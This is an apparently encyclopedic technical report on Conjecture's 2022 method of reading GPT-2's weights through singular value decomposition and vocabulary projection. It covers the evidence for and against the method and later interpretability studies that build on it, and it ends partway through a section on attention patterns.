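# Conjecture's 2022 finding on the singular value decomposition of transformer weights, and what became of its interpretability program

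## The method: reading a model's weights as lists of words

The singular value decomposition of transformer weights is a way to find out what a language model has learned by factoring its weights, the numbers it stores, without running the model on any text. Beren Millidge and Sid Black, who worked at the London AI safety company Conjecture, described it in a post of 28 November 2022. They factored weight matrices of GPT-2, a family of OpenAI language models, and turned the resulting directions into lists of vocabulary items. They found that most of the leading lists in the later blocks read as coherent groups of words. They also reported that deleting one such direction made the matching words less likely in the model's output. Conjecture gave up this line of research within months. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a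 trained network.

### The parts of a transformer that the method uses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium, the model that Millidge and Black studied most closely. The model carries one such vector for each token of the text from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In researchers' terms, each component "reads from" the stream by taking its input through a linear map, and "writes to" it by adding its output through another. At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary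 by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output embedding. A higher score makes the token a more likely continuation. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the input and output embeddings.

GPT-2 medium has 24 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens, using 16 heads that work in parallel. Each head has four small matrices (query, key, value and output), which Elhage and colleagues regroup into two products. The QK matrix determines how much the head attends to each earlier token, and the OV matrix determines what the head writes from the tokens it attends to. An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium measures 1,024 by 1,024, but the value matrix first compresses its input to 64 numbers, so the product has rank 64, meaning it responds to only 64 independent directions.

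The MLP layer processes each token separately. An input matrix W_in turns the 1,024 numbers of the residual stream into 4,096 numbers, called neurons. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron separately, and an output matrix W_out maps the results back to 1,024 numbers.

Researchers began with individual neurons, which seem the obvious unit to study, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of 1,024 dimensions has only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Millidge and Black doubted that networks use all of this extra capacity, but thought it almost certain that they use some of it. On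 this view, a concept corresponds to a direction that involves many neurons, and interpreting the network requires finding those directions.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect its 1,024 coordinates to be meaningful. Millidge and Black guessed that the weight matrices would reveal the important directions, since a matrix amplifies some directions far more than others.

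### The factorization

The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes that guess precise. It writes any matrix M as

M = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where r is the rank of M, the strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are positive numbers called singular values, the vectors uᵢ have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the vectors vᵢ. Applied to an input x, the sum becomes

Mx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

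Each term measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and outputs that much of uᵢ. We can call vᵢ the read direction and uᵢ the write direction. The read directions are perpendicular, so the terms do not interfere. For example, an input of exactly v₂ produces only σ₂u₂.

The terms are ordered by how much M stretches their input vectors. M stretches v₁ more than any other input of length one, v₂ more than any other such input perpendicular to v₁, and so on. Keeping only the first k terms gives the rank-k matrix closest to M, measured by the sum of squared errors. The leading terms are therefore expected to capture most of what a weight matrix does.

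In standard usage, the columns of U are the left singular vectors and the columns of V are the right ones. Millidge and Black's post omits the transpose from the factorization and swaps "left" and "right" when explaining it. The roles of the vectors also depend on how the input is written. The formulas above put the input to the right of the matrix, as a column. Much of the transformer literature puts it to the left, as a row, which makes the left singular vector the input direction and the right one the output direction. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the SVD to attention heads in the image model CLIP, follows the row convention and so looks for output directions among the right singular vectors. This report keeps the column convention, so v is always the input direction and u the output direction.

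### From a direction to a list of words

The procedure itself is short.

1. Take a weight matrix that connects to the residual stream: the OV matrix of one head, or the W_in or W_out of one MLP layer.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. For W_in these are the read directions vᵢ, and for W_out the write directions uᵢ; the vectors on the other side live in the space of 4,096 neurons. For an OV matrix both sides lie in the stream, and the write directions describe what the head adds.
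4. Multiply each singular direction by the output embedding. This gives one score for each of the 50,257 tokens, namely the dot product of the direction with that token's vector.
5. Sort the tokens by score and read the top ten or fifteen.

Steps 4 and 5 together are the token projection. For a write direction the scores have a concrete interpretation. Suppose a head adds some multiple c of u to the residual stream and no later layer alters it. Then the logit of each token changes by c times that token's score, and the tokens at the top of the list are the ones that the head has made more likely. (This leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step, as most such calculations do.)

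For a read direction, the same multiplication is only an approximation. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that an exact translation would need an inverse of the embedding matrix, but they recommended against using one. People look only at the highest scores because 50,000 are too many to read, and the highest scores under the usual pseudo-inverse represent the whole vector badly. Those under the plain embedding matrix represent it fairly well in GPT-2 medium.

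The method produces many lists. The model's 384 heads have 64 write directions each, or 24,576 in total, and each of its 48 MLP matrices supplies up to 1,024 more. TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, makes the lists easy to produce. Its *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* module returns the singular vectors of any OV, W_in or W_out matrix. The documentation warns that numerical instability makes the output differ between devices and that the library's default settings do not reproduce the original post very well.

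A toy model with two dimensions and four tokens shows the arithmetic. Let the matrix be

M = 3·(1,0)(1,0)ᵀ + 1·(0,1)(0,1)ᵀ

so that its singular directions are (1,0), with strength 3, and (0,1), with strength 1. Here each term happens to write the same direction that it reads. The token scores are as follows.

| Token | Embedding | Score on (1,0) | Score on (0,1) | Score on (−1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
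| fire | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| flame | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| ice | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Monday | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The list for the stronger direction is fire, flame, Monday, ice, and a reader going by the top two entries would label it "fire". The list for the weaker direction starts with Monday, and flame is second with a much lower score. The strengths, 3 and 1, determine the order of the lists but don't affect the scores.

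The last column shows what happens when the sign flips. Since (−u)(−v)ᵀ equals uvᵀ, the SVD does not fix the sign of a pair of singular vectors, and a program may return either (1,0) or (−1,0) for the stronger term. With (−1,0), the list runs ice, Monday, flame, fire. Both ends of the direction reflect what the matrix does. Given the input (1,0), the matrix outputs (3,0), which raises the score of "fire" by 3 and lowers that of "ice" by 3; given (−1,0), it does the reverse. The same term produces both effects, so a careful reader prints both lists. Millidge and Black found a real case of fire opposed to ice in one head of GPT-2 medium.

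A word list drawn from the write side describes a term's effect, and finding what triggers the term requires projecting the read side as well. If the matrix were instead 3·(1,0)(0,1)ᵀ + 1·(0,1)(1,0)ᵀ, the write directions and their word lists would be the same as before, but the stronger term would read (0,1). In this model, the token "Monday" would then push the output towards "fire".

### What was new in it

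The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced token projection in 2020 as the "logit lens", in *interpreting GPT*, by applying GPT-2's output step to the residual stream halfway through the network. The intermediate vectors made sense as guesses at the next token. In a sentence that called GPT-3 "an aut…", for example, the model's earlier guess at the continuation was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to "oregressive". The method isn't guaranteed to work, because each layer could in principle rotate the stream, and the projection would then yield nonsense. Nostalgebraist argued that training has little reason to change the basis between layers, because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. Every word list from a singular direction also depends on the basis staying consistent. But the logit lens projects activations, the vectors that arise when the model processes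 a particular text, whereas singular directions come from the weights.

Dar and colleagues applied the projection to weights instead of activations. Geva and others had already done this for the output weights of single MLP neurons, and Dar and colleagues extended it to all the model's weights, concentrating on GPT-2 medium. They also split each attention head's OV matrix into 64 terms. Like the terms of an SVD, each reads one direction and writes another, but theirs are the columns of the value matrix paired with the rows of the output matrix, just as training left them. If one scrambled a head's 64 internal coordinates and unscrambled them in the output matrix, the head would compute the same thing, but every one of these terms would change. The SVD would stay the same because it depends only on the product of the two matrices.

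For the MLP layers, Millidge and Black had a more practical objection. They tried the code of Dar and colleagues and thought the published examples were cherry-picked, because most neurons gave lists that mixed unrelated words. They took this as a sign that the neuron was the wrong unit to analyze, and factored the whole weight matrix instead.

Others had already factored the weights of image models. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) flattened the filters of a convolutional layer into the rows of a matrix, computed its SVD, and projected the network's activations onto the singular vectors. To interpret a direction, they still had to search for images that produced a strong response or optimize one from scratch. In a comment on the Conjecture post, Brown noted that singular directions in the image models were "at times more interpretable" than individual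 neurons. He also asked whether the method should work better in transformers because their residual stream is linear, which is close to Millidge and Black's own view.

Millidge and Black's contribution was to combine the SVD of a language model's weights with a projection onto the vocabulary. In the discussion under the post, the Conjecture side granted that the SVD was not new to neural networks, but said that earlier uses had mostly needed input data to determine what each vector represented. In a language model, the vocabulary can replace that data because it comes with the model and people can read it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) likewise cites the post for relating the output embedding to the singular vectors of OV matrices.

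### Why look at weights at all

Millidge and Black compared their method to static analysis in software engineering, where a tool inspects source code without executing it. A study of activations covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, out of an unlimited number, whereas the weights are finite and known in advance. Analyzing the weights also takes few resources, because it needs no dataset, long series of forward passes or storage for activations. Millidge and Black hoped the method might one day serve as a first line of defence, catching signs of harmful behaviour before anyone ran the model.

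The approach still attracts people because it requires few resources. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the output matrix, where the singular vectors on the vocabulary side already hold one score per token, so it needs only the matrix and the tokenizer. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which factors MLP weights, compares the approach with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Training them takes a lot of compute and introduces approximation error, whereas the SVD works directly on the model's parameters.

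A limitation of this method is that weights carry no information about particular inputs. An OV matrix determines everything a head could write, but the input determines where the head attends and how much of each read direction it finds there. A term with a large singular value may therefore contribute less than one with a smaller value if the residual stream rarely aligns with its read direction. Millidge and Black acknowledged this limitation. They thought the weights could probably reveal something about a network's average behaviour, but not necessarily about its extreme behaviour, which might matter most for safety. They proposed combining both kinds of evidence by tracing the activations from a given text through the singular directions of the weights.

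## What people and models found in the word lists

Most of the evidence in Millidge and Black's post comes from reading word lists. They printed lists for a selection of attention heads and MLP layers, then counted how many of the MLP lists made sense, first by hand and then with GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI. They did not do the same count for attention heads, because fifty directions for every head in GPT-2 medium would come to 19,200 lists, or about 100 hours of work by their estimate. For the heads, the post has only examples and general impressions.

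### Themes and failures in the attention heads

The clearest examples come from layer 22, near the end of the network.

| Head | Overall subject | Subjects of single directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 10 | Reading, writing and social media | Writing; recordings; journals and newspapers; Twitter |
| Layer 22, head 15 | Organizations and groups | Playing; musicians, theatre and film; teams |
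| Layer 22, head 8 | Places | Countries and cities, but also computer operating systems |
| Layer 22, head 3 | None | Frost; rain; killings and the undead; dogs |
| Layer 19, head 5 | Law | Lawsuits; prisons; insurance; marriages |

In most of these heads, the lists share a broad subject, and each direction covers one aspect of it. In head 3 of layer 22, each list is clear on its own, but the lists have little to do with each other.

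The tokens in the first direction rarely share a subject. Almost always, the most frequent tokens, such as "the" and "and", are at one end and the least frequent are at the other. The sign is arbitrary, so either group can appear in the top list. In head 3 it was the rare tokens, and a commenter later spotted "GoldMagikarp" among them, a string that became known for causing odd behavior in GPT models because it hardly appeared in their training data. Brown reported a similar pattern in image networks, where the first direction was systematically harder to interpret than the others. In one network it responded to something like fur or hair, a texture common to many classes of image.

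Among lower-ranked singular directions, the word lists at both ends often make sense. The two lists usually cover related ideas, such as hearing and listening, but sometimes they are opposites, as with fire and ice in head 3. Millidge and Black thought that opposites could share a direction with little downside, since both are seldom needed at once in a text. They guessed that the model's activations contain the same opposed pairs, but had not tested this.

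Other heads gave lists of punctuation marks, or lists with no recognizable pattern. The method hardly worked on QK matrices. Millidge and Black thought this was because attention often depends on how a text is arranged rather than on its subject. An induction head, for example, attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It does this for any token, so no particular set of words describes what it attends to.

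### The count by hand

An MLP layer has no separate heads and only two weight matrices, so a full count was feasible. Millidge and Black read the first 40 directions of all 24 W_in matrices in GPT-2 medium, 960 lists in all, in about six hours, or between two and three lists a minute. They called a direction readable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens, eleven or twelve in a list of fifteen, fitted one theme. They rejected lists that mixed two clear themes and any list they were unsure about.

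The share of readable directions rose almost steadily with depth. In the early blocks most lists made no sense, and those that did were often about grammar or spelling: adverbs in "-ly", pronouns, numbers, fragments of words. The words in some lists were only loosely related, such as words that might appear in sports reports. When directions were ordered by singular value, the first was unreadable, the share of readable ones was highest in the middle, and it declined among the later ones. From less systematic reading, Millidge and Black estimated that MLP directions stop making sense at about the hundredth of 1,024.

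The count relied on a subjective rule, the authors were judging their own method, and they gave no rate of agreement between readers. They described the labels as noisy and often debatable. Their headline figure, that 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later blocks were highly readable, also goes beyond the data, because the hand count stopped at 40 directions and the GPT-3 count at 30.

### The count with GPT-3

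For the automated count, Millidge and Black used an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, since the plain version tended to generate new word lists instead of answering the question. The first prompt, framed as a verbal aptitude test with six worked examples, asked what most of the words in a list had in common. A separate prompt gave GPT-3 the list and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was right. They counted a direction as readable only if GPT-3's first response named a theme and its second confirmed it. They tested the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large.

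The share of readable directions rose from about 40–50% in the early blocks to about 80–90% in the late ones, with a slight drop at the end. The small model reached about the same level as the large one in fewer blocks. These results support the hand count's finding on depth and extend it to two more models and to the W_out matrices.

With GPT-3's labels, about 70–80% of directions counted as readable at every position in the singular value order, from the first to the thirtieth. These results lacked the inverted U of the hand count, a difference Millidge and Black called "a major inconsistency". Part of the hand count's decline may lie beyond the thirtieth direction, where GPT-3 labelled nothing. But that would not explain the disagreement over the first direction, which the human readers rejected and GPT-3 apparently accepted.

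The prompts may explain why, though nobody has tested this inference. The first worked example is a list of very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "a", "in" and several punctuation marks. The answer given is that most of these words are prepositions, though only five of the fifteen are. The first singular direction tends to produce this kind of list, so the example led GPT-3 to find a theme where the human readers had found none. The checking prompt may also have raised the scores for later singular directions. The human readers were looking for a shared meaning, but the prompt allowed any "syntactic or semantic regularity", and one of its examples approves the answer that most of the words are verbs.

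Other examples in the prompts are strict. One list contains "balloons", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA" (the US aviation regulator), and the checking prompt gives "no shared semantic meaning" as the correct answer. About ten of its fifteen words concern flight or the air, just below the human threshold, but GPT-3 had only a handful of examples from which to infer that threshold. Millidge and Black found that the results depended heavily on the choice of examples. GPT-3 reported themes in meaningless lists when given too many positive examples and rejected everything when given too many negative ones. An example about fire could make it find fire-related themes everywhere. Adding one more example sometimes made the answers much worse.

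The researchers had no correct answers to test the prompts against, so they checked the output on lists they knew, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement to their own. They suspected that the checking prompt had only partly corrected GPT-3's bias towards calling lists readable. They could have measured this bias by giving GPT-3 lists drawn from random directions and counting how many it accepted, but the post reports no such figure. The rise with depth is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, since a constant bias would raise the early and late blocks alike.

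### What the random matrices rule out

Millidge and Black also applied the procedure to matrices of random Gaussian numbers, whose singular vectors are random directions in the residual stream. They found no themes in the resulting word lists. If the output embedding turned any direction into a coherent list, or if a willing reader could find a theme in any fifteen tokens, these lists would have had themes too. The themes in the original lists must therefore come from something in the trained weights.

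The word lists might be readable for reasons other than the SVD. An OV matrix in GPT-2 can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Suppose one of its singular directions yields words about lawsuits and another yields words about prisons. A direction halfway between them would yield both, and a reader would still label it "law". In a head with a single broad subject, almost any direction in that subspace might therefore be readable, including ones the SVD would never return. Millidge and Black did not make the fair comparison, which is with random directions from the same subspace or, for an MLP matrix, with random mixtures of its 40 leading singular directions.

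Head 3 of layer 22 is better evidence for the SVD than the heads with a uniform subject, because the SVD gives it separate directions for frost and dogs. A mixture of those directions would produce a jumble of the two subjects. However, this is only one head, and the authors chose it.

They also did not count how many neurons were interpretable. Their case against neurons rests on their impression from running Dar and colleagues' code. Reading forty neurons from each layer by the same rule would have taken about six more hours and allowed a direct comparison. The closest thing to that comparison is Brown's remark about image networks, which was also an impression.

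### Readable dimensions without a language model

One commenter pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old technique from information retrieval, gives similar results. It starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document, reduces the weight of very frequent words, and takes the SVD of the table. The resulting dimensions are also readable, at least after a further rotation. The commenter recalled that both ends of a dimension often make sense and sometimes form opposites, much as in GPT-2. Because the procedure uses only word counts, readable dimensions are weak evidence that a system is doing "semantic processing".

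The commenter suggested that the comparison could also mean that much of what we call semantic processing in people is simple statistical association too. They thought the loose clusters in GPT-2's early layers might match the dimensions of latent semantic analysis, and that the later layers might add relationships that word counts don't directly show. They said somebody could test this.

The comparison with random matrices does not answer this objection, because a table of word counts isn't random either. Words that occur together in the training text will leave traces in the weights whether or not the model uses each singular direction as a unit, so the lists can be readable without showing that it does. Finding out requires experiments on a running model, such as deleting a direction and measuring the effect.

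### Later readings

Later work also found that readable directions are concentrated near the end of a network. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) examined the OV matrices of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. It found no readable heads in layer 0, one in layer 5 (with terms from politics and chemistry), and nine in layer 11, the last layer. Only four of those nine had a subject in the ordinary sense (gender, places, jobs, and people's names). Four others dealt with formatting, punctuation, letters and numbers, or parts of words, and one mostly returned words similar to its input.

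Molina projected the read directions as well as the write directions, so the lists come in pairs. In the head for jobs and industries, "Dairy" leads to "USDA", the US agriculture department, and "trading" leads to "Sales". Molina also had some success with QK matrices. One pair in the first layer connected "self", "class" and "import" with "Python". In the last layer's heads, the query side had the same subjects as the OV matrices, but the key side had no clear pattern. This suggests that the failure Millidge and Black reported is not total. But Molina printed only one sign of each direction, whichever came closest to some token's embedding, which favours lists with at least one strong match. Molina also did not compare the results with random directions or neurons.

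The CLIP study, *From Weights to Concepts*, is larger. It covered the 4,096 write directions in the last four layers of one CLIP model and described each with phrases from ConceptNet, a database of more than 1.3 million concepts, instead of tokens. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, rated the coherence of each description from 1 to 5. The study also measured fidelity by adding up the vectors of the chosen phrases and checking how close the sum came to the original direction.

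Describing a direction by its nearest phrases, as token projection does with tokens, gave very coherent descriptions with poor fidelity, and longer lists hardly helped. The nearest phrases resembled one another and covered only a small part of the direction. A method that chose each new phrase to account for what was still missing came much closer to the direction, but its phrases were less coherent. Nobody has checked GPT-2 in this way, but if the same holds there, fifteen words about fire may describe the top of a direction accurately and leave out most of the rest.

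The study's own method also picks phrases that account for what the earlier ones leave out, but it favours phrases similar to those already chosen. The results look much like the GPT-2 examples. One head in the last layer handles colours, with separate directions for red, purple and blue, and similar colour heads appear in a smaller and a larger CLIP model. But favouring similar phrases tends to raise coherence scores, so the ratings partly reflect how the method selects phrases. Even with 50 phrases, no method reproduced every direction, and both coherence and fidelity were lower in the earlier layers.

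The study used a random baseline when it edited the model, but not for the readability ratings. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, CLIP tends to rely on the background. GPT-5-mini picked out the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set their singular values to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of pictures. Removing the same number of singular values at random instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 72.0% overall and 45.1% on the hardest group. The descriptions therefore carry information about what the directions do. But the random baseline also used singular directions, so the experiment doesn't show that they are better units than other directions in the same matrices.

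*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* examines the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions in three recent language models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. It only partly tests Millidge and Black's finding, because it factors the output matrix and not the attention or MLP weights. In GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens for the first direction are punctuation and common words, as in GPT-2, and those for later directions are software terms or words in capitals such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED". For several of Gemma's leading directions, they are English words spelled as in old printed books, where a long s looks like an f ("Houfe", "pleafure"). For another, they are adverbs such as "ironically" and "needlessly". Most of Qwen's directions mix unrelated languages and topics, and the paper withholds the full Qwen lists because some contain offensive words.

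The paper treats these clusters as traces of the training data, and takes Gemma's old spellings as a sign that Google trained it on many scanned books. This roughly fits the comparison with latent semantic analysis. The clusters also mean that the output embedding, which every token projection relies on, has readable directions of its own. Some of the themes in GPT-2's lists could come from the embedding, if the leading directions of an OV or MLP matrix happen to line up with the embedding's leading directions.

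Instead of asking people or a model to rate the lists, the paper computes a score, the average cosine similarity between the output vectors of the top 20 tokens:

score = 2/(k(k−1)) · Σ cos(wₐ, w_b), summed over all pairs a < b, with k = 20

A score of 1 would mean that all 20 vectors point the same way. The averages were 0.39 for Gemma, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B. The score is a poor guide to readability. Gemma's adverbs, which any reader would recognize as a group, score 0.28, while a set of Korean characters in Qwen with little meaning in common scores 0.64. The score also lacks a baseline from random directions. Tokens that all rank highly on one direction tend to have similar vectors anyway, and without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of each average goes beyond this effect.

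## Whether the model uses these directions: mathematical limits and tests on running models

Some reasons to doubt that a model computes with its singular directions follow from the mathematics alone. The SVD splits any matrix into perpendicular directions, even if the matrix's useful directions are not perpendicular. A two-dimensional example with a few features is enough to show the problems this causes.

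### More features than directions

The SVD returns at most as many directions as the rank of the matrix. If the model stores more features than that in superposition, the SVD cannot recover them all.

Suppose a plane holds three features at 120 degrees to each other: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). A matrix reads each feature and writes it back, the first with weight 2 and the others with weight 1:

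M = 2f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 2.5·(1,0)(1,0)ᵀ + 1.5·(0,1)(0,1)ᵀ

The right-hand side is the SVD. Its first direction is f₁, but its second, (0,1), is none of the features. That direction scores 0.87 on f₂ and −0.87 on f₃, so a reader who printed the words at both ends would find those for f₂ in one list and those for f₃ in the other. The two would look like opposites, although they are separate features in the matrix. Some of the opposed pairs in GPT-2 may have arisen this way. One commenter on the post suspected that the distinction between the two ends was misleading and recommended factorizations that allow only nonnegative numbers.

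Millidge accepted that the SVD cannot recover a dense packing of features, but replied that a singular direction might still be a useful average of related features if the network packs them close together. Conjecture was also trying sparse coding, which can return more directions than there are dimensions. In another reply, Millidge conceded that the network might do its real semantic processing along mixtures of several singular directions, and that the method could not rule this out.

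### Directions that rotate into each other

In the toy model with fire, flame, ice and Monday, the two singular directions have strengths 3 and 1. If both strengths were 3, the matrix would be three times the identity, and any two perpendicular directions would be valid singular directions. A program could then return the direction (0.71, 0.71), on which "fire", "flame" and "Monday" all score 0.71.

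Strengths that are merely close cause nearly the same trouble. Adding a small number ε to both off-diagonal entries of the toy matrix turns its singular directions by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε/(σ₁ − σ₂)

With ε = 0.05, the directions turn by 1.4 degrees when their strengths are 3 and 1, but by 39 degrees when their strengths are 3 and 2.98, which makes each new direction almost an even mixture of the original two.

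A commenter raised this problem because a graph in the post seemed to show nearly all the singular values of an OV matrix at the same level. Millidge replied that the graph was misleading because it included the drop to zero after the 64th value, which squeezed the others together. On a corrected graph, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was very close to its neighbors. If they start near 10, as the commenter estimated from the first graph, neighboring values differ by 4 or 5% on average. These gaps are enough to protect the directions from rounding errors, but not from larger changes to the weights.

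The MLP matrices may be more prone to mixing. Millidge said that their singular values follow a power law, which makes the relative gap between neighboring values inversely proportional to their position in the order. Mixing could partly explain why MLP directions stop making sense at about the hundredth, though nobody has tested this. It would also fit the TransformerLens warning about results that differ between devices.

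### Strength and importance

A large singular value does not guarantee that a direction matters to the model. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares large and small singular values in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. It uses random matrix theory, which predicts the range of singular values for a matrix of random numbers, and treats values outside that range as a sign of learning. In several MLP matrices, it finds values both above and below that range, and their read directions line up with the main directions in which the model's activations vary.

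Staats and colleagues then deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in both types of MLP matrix, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. They point out that these matrices are not square, so all their singular values start above zero, and training can store information by lowering a value as well as raising it.

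In BERT, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning the model on yes/no questions, but it fell sharply when they deleted them afterwards. They suggest that alignment training may also depend on small singular values, but question answering was the only kind of fine-tuning they tested. If they are right, it would weaken the case for screening a model by reading its leading directions, since the effects of late training might lie in the directions with the smallest singular values.

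### Deleting the fire direction

Removing a singular direction from a matrix takes one subtraction:

M′ = M − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The other terms stay as they were.

Millidge and Black deleted single directions from head 3 of layer 22 in GPT-2 medium, then gave the model a prompt that strongly cued the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" substantially compared with deleting other directions. Deleting a direction about ice raised the log-probability of "fire", so the ice direction had evidently been lowering it on this prompt.

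The post describes this result for one prompt and one target word. It places the fire direction in head 1 in the passage on searching for concepts, but in head 3 elsewhere. Head 3 is more likely, because the post's example of fire opposed to ice comes from that head.

The experiment is evidence that the head wrote along the fire direction on this prompt and that the few remaining layers did not undo it. It is weaker evidence that singular directions are the right unit of analysis, because deleting any direction with a high score for "fire" could have had a similar effect. The experiment included only other singular directions for comparison.

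A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Millidge and Black attributed this to many layers doing similar processing. A commenter proposed removing every write direction related to fire, but only from the direct path to the output, and seeing how far accuracy fell on sentences where the next word is "fire". This would have measured how much these directions contribute to the model's handling of the word. Millidge and Black called it a good idea and said they would work along those lines.

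### Searching for a concept

Millidge and Black also ran the method in reverse. They turned a set of query words into a vector and looked for singular directions whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.15. For two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so this threshold is well above chance but still admits loose matches. A query about fire returned the fire direction, as well as directions about ice and rain that had strongly negative similarities.

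A list of top tokens captures only part of a singular direction. When Millidge and Black used a direction's top tokens as the search query, the resulting vector had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length. They did not know why, but thought a better similarity function might help. The CLIP study later found the same weakness in descriptions made from nearest phrases.

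### Whether the word list predicts the effect

The word list for a write direction is in effect a prediction about the output, and the prediction holds if later layers do not change the direction. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested such predictions in Gemma-2-2B. They added a direction to the residual stream, measured how much each token's score changed at the end of up to eight short texts, and compared the average changes with the token projection.

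For directions from the MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was about 0.91 in the last layer and between 0.35 and 0.69 in the seven layers before it. In the first six layers it was between −0.03 and 0.07, so the word lists there were almost useless as predictions. The figures may not carry over exactly to GPT-2, because these directions came from slices of each matrix in a different model. But they suggest another explanation for the unreadable lists in GPT-2's early blocks. Later layers may use the directions there in ways that a projection onto the output vocabulary cannot show.

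### Which directions a task needs

Later researchers have mostly used the SVD as a coordinate system. They split a matrix into singular directions, run the model, and find out which directions matter. This method can work whether or not the word lists make sense.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They gave each singular direction a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1 and trained only these weights, minimizing

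KL(original ‖ masked) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from the original ones, and the second rewards dropping directions. The researchers used three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence in which Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and the correct completion is "Mary". In the greater-than task, it must complete a range of years with a year later than the first. In the pronoun task, it must complete a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name.

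| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The low match on the greater-than task may be less serious than it looks, since many years are correct answers. The researchers deleted dropped directions only in the QK matrices. In the OV and MLP matrices, a dropped direction stays in the model but receives its input from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different answer. The 3.2% are therefore roughly the directions that have to respond to the difference between the two prompts, and the model might not work without the others.

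One of the dropped directions shows that a readable word list does not mean the model uses the direction to choose between pronouns. The leading direction of head 7 in layer 11 has the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her", and its singular value, 22.07, is the highest among the pronoun directions that the paper lists. Its weight in the mask was almost zero. The model activated it about equally on "he" prompts (0.755) and "she" prompts (0.774), so it did not help to choose between them. Only running the model distinguished it from a direction in head 9 of layer 10, which has a similar, equally readable list and a singular value of only 9.15. That direction's activation changed from −0.273 on "he" prompts to 0.652 on "she" prompts, and the mask kept it in full.

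Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the pronoun directions with their averages from prompts of the opposite gender. At the directions' natural strength, this turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". At double strength the figures were 100% and 67%, and at five times the strength every prediction changed. This is much better evidence than the single fire prompt, because it covers about 300 prompts and the effects match the words in the lists. But the researchers added the change to the final residual stream, so the experiment tests only the direct effect on the output.

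They also report that the method reproduced the model's behavior substantially better with the selected directions than with the strongest or randomly chosen ones, so the strongest directions are not always the most useful. But both baselines consist of singular directions, so the comparison cannot show that another set of axes would do worse. The paper says that the link between singular directions and causally relevant subroutines "lacks formal justification".

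### Attention patterns, where the word lists failed

Millidge and Black had no success with QK matrices, but the SVD can describe attention without any words. The score that a head gives to a pair of tokens, with vectors r and s, splits into one contribution per singular direction:

rᵀMs = Σ σᵢ(uᵢ·r)(vᵢ·s)

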